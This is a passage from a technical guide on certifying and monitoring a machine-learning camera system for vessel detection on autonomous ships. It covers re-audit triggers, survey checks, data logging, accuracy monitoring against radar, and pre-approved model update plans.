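Koch and colleagues accept only frozen models, but even these need a re-audit from time to time. When the authority approves a module, it sets the conditions that trigger a re-audit, which can be a fixed interval or a change to the software or hardware. The authority also keeps a list of approved modules, decides whether a change requires a re-audit, and determines how much to test again.

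The table applies this to four changes.

| Change | Trigger | What to retest | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera | Event | Recognition, detection range, bearings and delay | The hazard analysis |
| Retrained model | Event | Recognition, false alarms, and bearings calculated from the new boxes | The camera's alignment |
| New trade route | Event, although nothing on board changes | Recognition of local vessels, the weighted miss rate and the risk calculation | Bearing geometry and delay |
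| Gradual change in traffic | Time, or a limit on a monitored figure | Encounter numbers, the risk calculation and recognition of new vessel types | The other tests, if the equipment is unchanged |

Koch and colleagues would re-audit both modules after any change of camera. Even a camera with the same resolution can produce different colours or blur small objects. The maker can mount the old and new cameras side by side to film the same boats. If the new camera detects all of a sample of 300 boats that the old one detected, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such boats. This comparison would reveal a serious loss of accuracy, but it cannot replace the full accuracy test.

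If the maker retrains the model to recognise buoys, Koch and colleagues want proof that it still does everything the old version did. A new version can detect more boats overall and still have new faults. Suppose it finds 12 boats that the old one missed, but misses nine that the old one found. It finds three more boats in total, but if all nine new misses are white yachts, the maker has introduced a hazard.

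A new route is easy to overlook as a change because the equipment stays the same. The operational design domain (ODD) may list fishing boats, but on the new coast these may be wooden canoes that were not in the model's training data. The owner should treat the new route as an operational change and review the concept of operations (ConOps) and the risk assessment.

Traffic can change without any event that would trigger a re-audit. If a ship's encounters with fishing boats grow by 10% a year, they rise from 500 a year to about 805 after five years, and the expected number of collisions rises by 61%. An audit every five years would detect this too late. It would be better to re-audit when the yearly count reaches 25% above the assumed number, which would happen in the third year for this ship.

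### Surveys and what they can check

A MASS Safety Certificate remains valid only if the ship has its surveys on time. The last column lists checks a surveyor could make on the bearing sensor.

| Survey | What the Code calls for | Checks on the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Complete inspection and testing of the autonomous functions and any link to shore | The whole installed system |
| Annual and intermediate | General inspection, with tests as appropriate and a review of operating records | Checksum, settings, camera alignment and the year's monitoring results |
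| Renewal | Inspection with tests | Accuracy on recent encounters |
| Additional | A check after major repairs or modifications, including some software updates and changes to the ConOps | The retests for that change |

A surveyor who spends a day on board in port may not see any fishing boats at sea. Running stored pictures through the model can confirm that the software has not changed, but not that the model still suits the traffic. The Submitter's proposed survey requirements should therefore include results from monitoring at sea.

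The surveyor also has to know which version the Administration approved. IACS, the classification societies' association, proposed in its *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) that the record attached to the certificate show the certified software version and which version changes require a new check or survey. The form that IMO adopted two months later has no field for this. Until it does, the owner can ask the Administration to enter the model's checksum and settings in the description of key systems.

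### What the 30-day log is good for

Under the Code, ships should keep data for at least 30 days, and the data must be detailed enough to reconstruct the operation, including automated decisions and any remote operation. The Administration and accident investigators can request the data. Maritime UK (2023) sets the same 30-day minimum in its UK industry code and asks operators to record remote commands along with the ship's response.

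Thirty days should normally be long enough to secure the data after a collision, but too short to reveal a slow decline in the camera's performance. The coastal ship meets about 41 fishing boats in that time, and even if the camera detects them all, its true miss rate could still be 7%. The owner should therefore keep a summary of every encounter for as long as the approval lasts.

Storing all the video uncompressed would be impractical, because at 15 full-size pictures a second for 12 hours a day, the camera produces nearly 300 terabytes in 30 days. But heavy compression can erase a boat ten pixels long. A reasonable compromise is to compress the continuous video and keep full-resolution pictures around every detection and radar echo, plus a random sample of the rest. The log also needs the model's checksum, its confidence scores, the other sensors' data and the operator's actions.

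### Monitoring accuracy without ground truth

Nobody labels the camera images during a voyage, so the owner cannot measure the miss rate directly. Comparing the camera with the other sensors is a partial substitute. For example, software can count the boats that the radar tracked within a mile in good visibility but the camera system never detected, and a person can check each one on the video.

At the permitted rate of one in 1,000, the ship would have one such miss every two years. An alarm at the third miss within a year would go off by chance in only about 1.4% of years. But if the miss rate rose to 1%, the third miss would take about seven months to appear. Pooling the records of 20 ships with the same model would reveal the rise much sooner. An alarm at five misses in a month across the fleet would go off falsely about once in 50 years, while a rise to 1% on all the ships would have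 a 92% chance of triggering it in the first month.

This count leaves out boats that both sensors missed, so it overstates the camera's performance, especially in high waves. Recorded video can reveal some problems earlier. When the camera detects a boat at half a mile, software can trace it back through the recording to find when it first covered ten pixels. If the delay between that moment and the detection grows over several months, the lens may be dirty or the ship may be meeting unfamiliar boats.

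To look for boats that no sensor reported, people can review random video clips, and the owner can occasionally charter a boat to cross the ship's path in difficult light. The owner should also track false alarms, operator interventions and the share of time outside the ODD. The approval conditions should state what happens when a figure exceeds its limit. For example, the ship might slow down, as it would if the camera had failed, until the maker finds the cause.

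### Approving planned updates in advance

A frozen model keeps its known faults until someone approves a replacement. If the maker discovers in March that the model fails to detect white boats against cliffs, and a full audit takes until autumn, ships sail until then with a fault that retraining might have fixed. An Administration could shorten the delay by approving an update plan along with the first version. The plan would state what the maker may change, which tests the new version must pass and how the ship can return to the old one.

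A numbering scheme of the kind that IACS proposed could separate routine updates from larger ones:

- **Version 3.2.1** is a security patch that leaves the model unchanged. The maker checks the outputs and timing on stored pictures.
- **Version 3.3** is a model retrained on more pictures for the same camera, vessel types and ODD. It enters service after passing the agreed test.
- **Version 4.0** adds vessel types, a different camera or a wider ODD, and requires a re-audit.

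The maker can collect evidence for version 3.3 by running it on the fleet's recordings while the old model stays in service.

The main danger is that frequent updates, like repeated attempts at the first audit, give unsuitable models more chances to pass by luck. Three versions a year would mean 15 chances in five years. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require every version to be tested on new encounters. Once a year, the authority should also run its own test on pictures the maker has never seen.

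Existing rules seem to leave room for such plans. Koch and colleagues allow simplified checks for some software changes. The MASS Code calls for an additional survey after certain updates, but the Administration may decide how much of the risk assessment to repeat. Advance approval is reasonable for retraining within the same limits, provided that every new model is tested before it is installed. Operators may have learned where the old version tends to fail, so the plan should also include telling them before the update that the new one may fail elsewhere.
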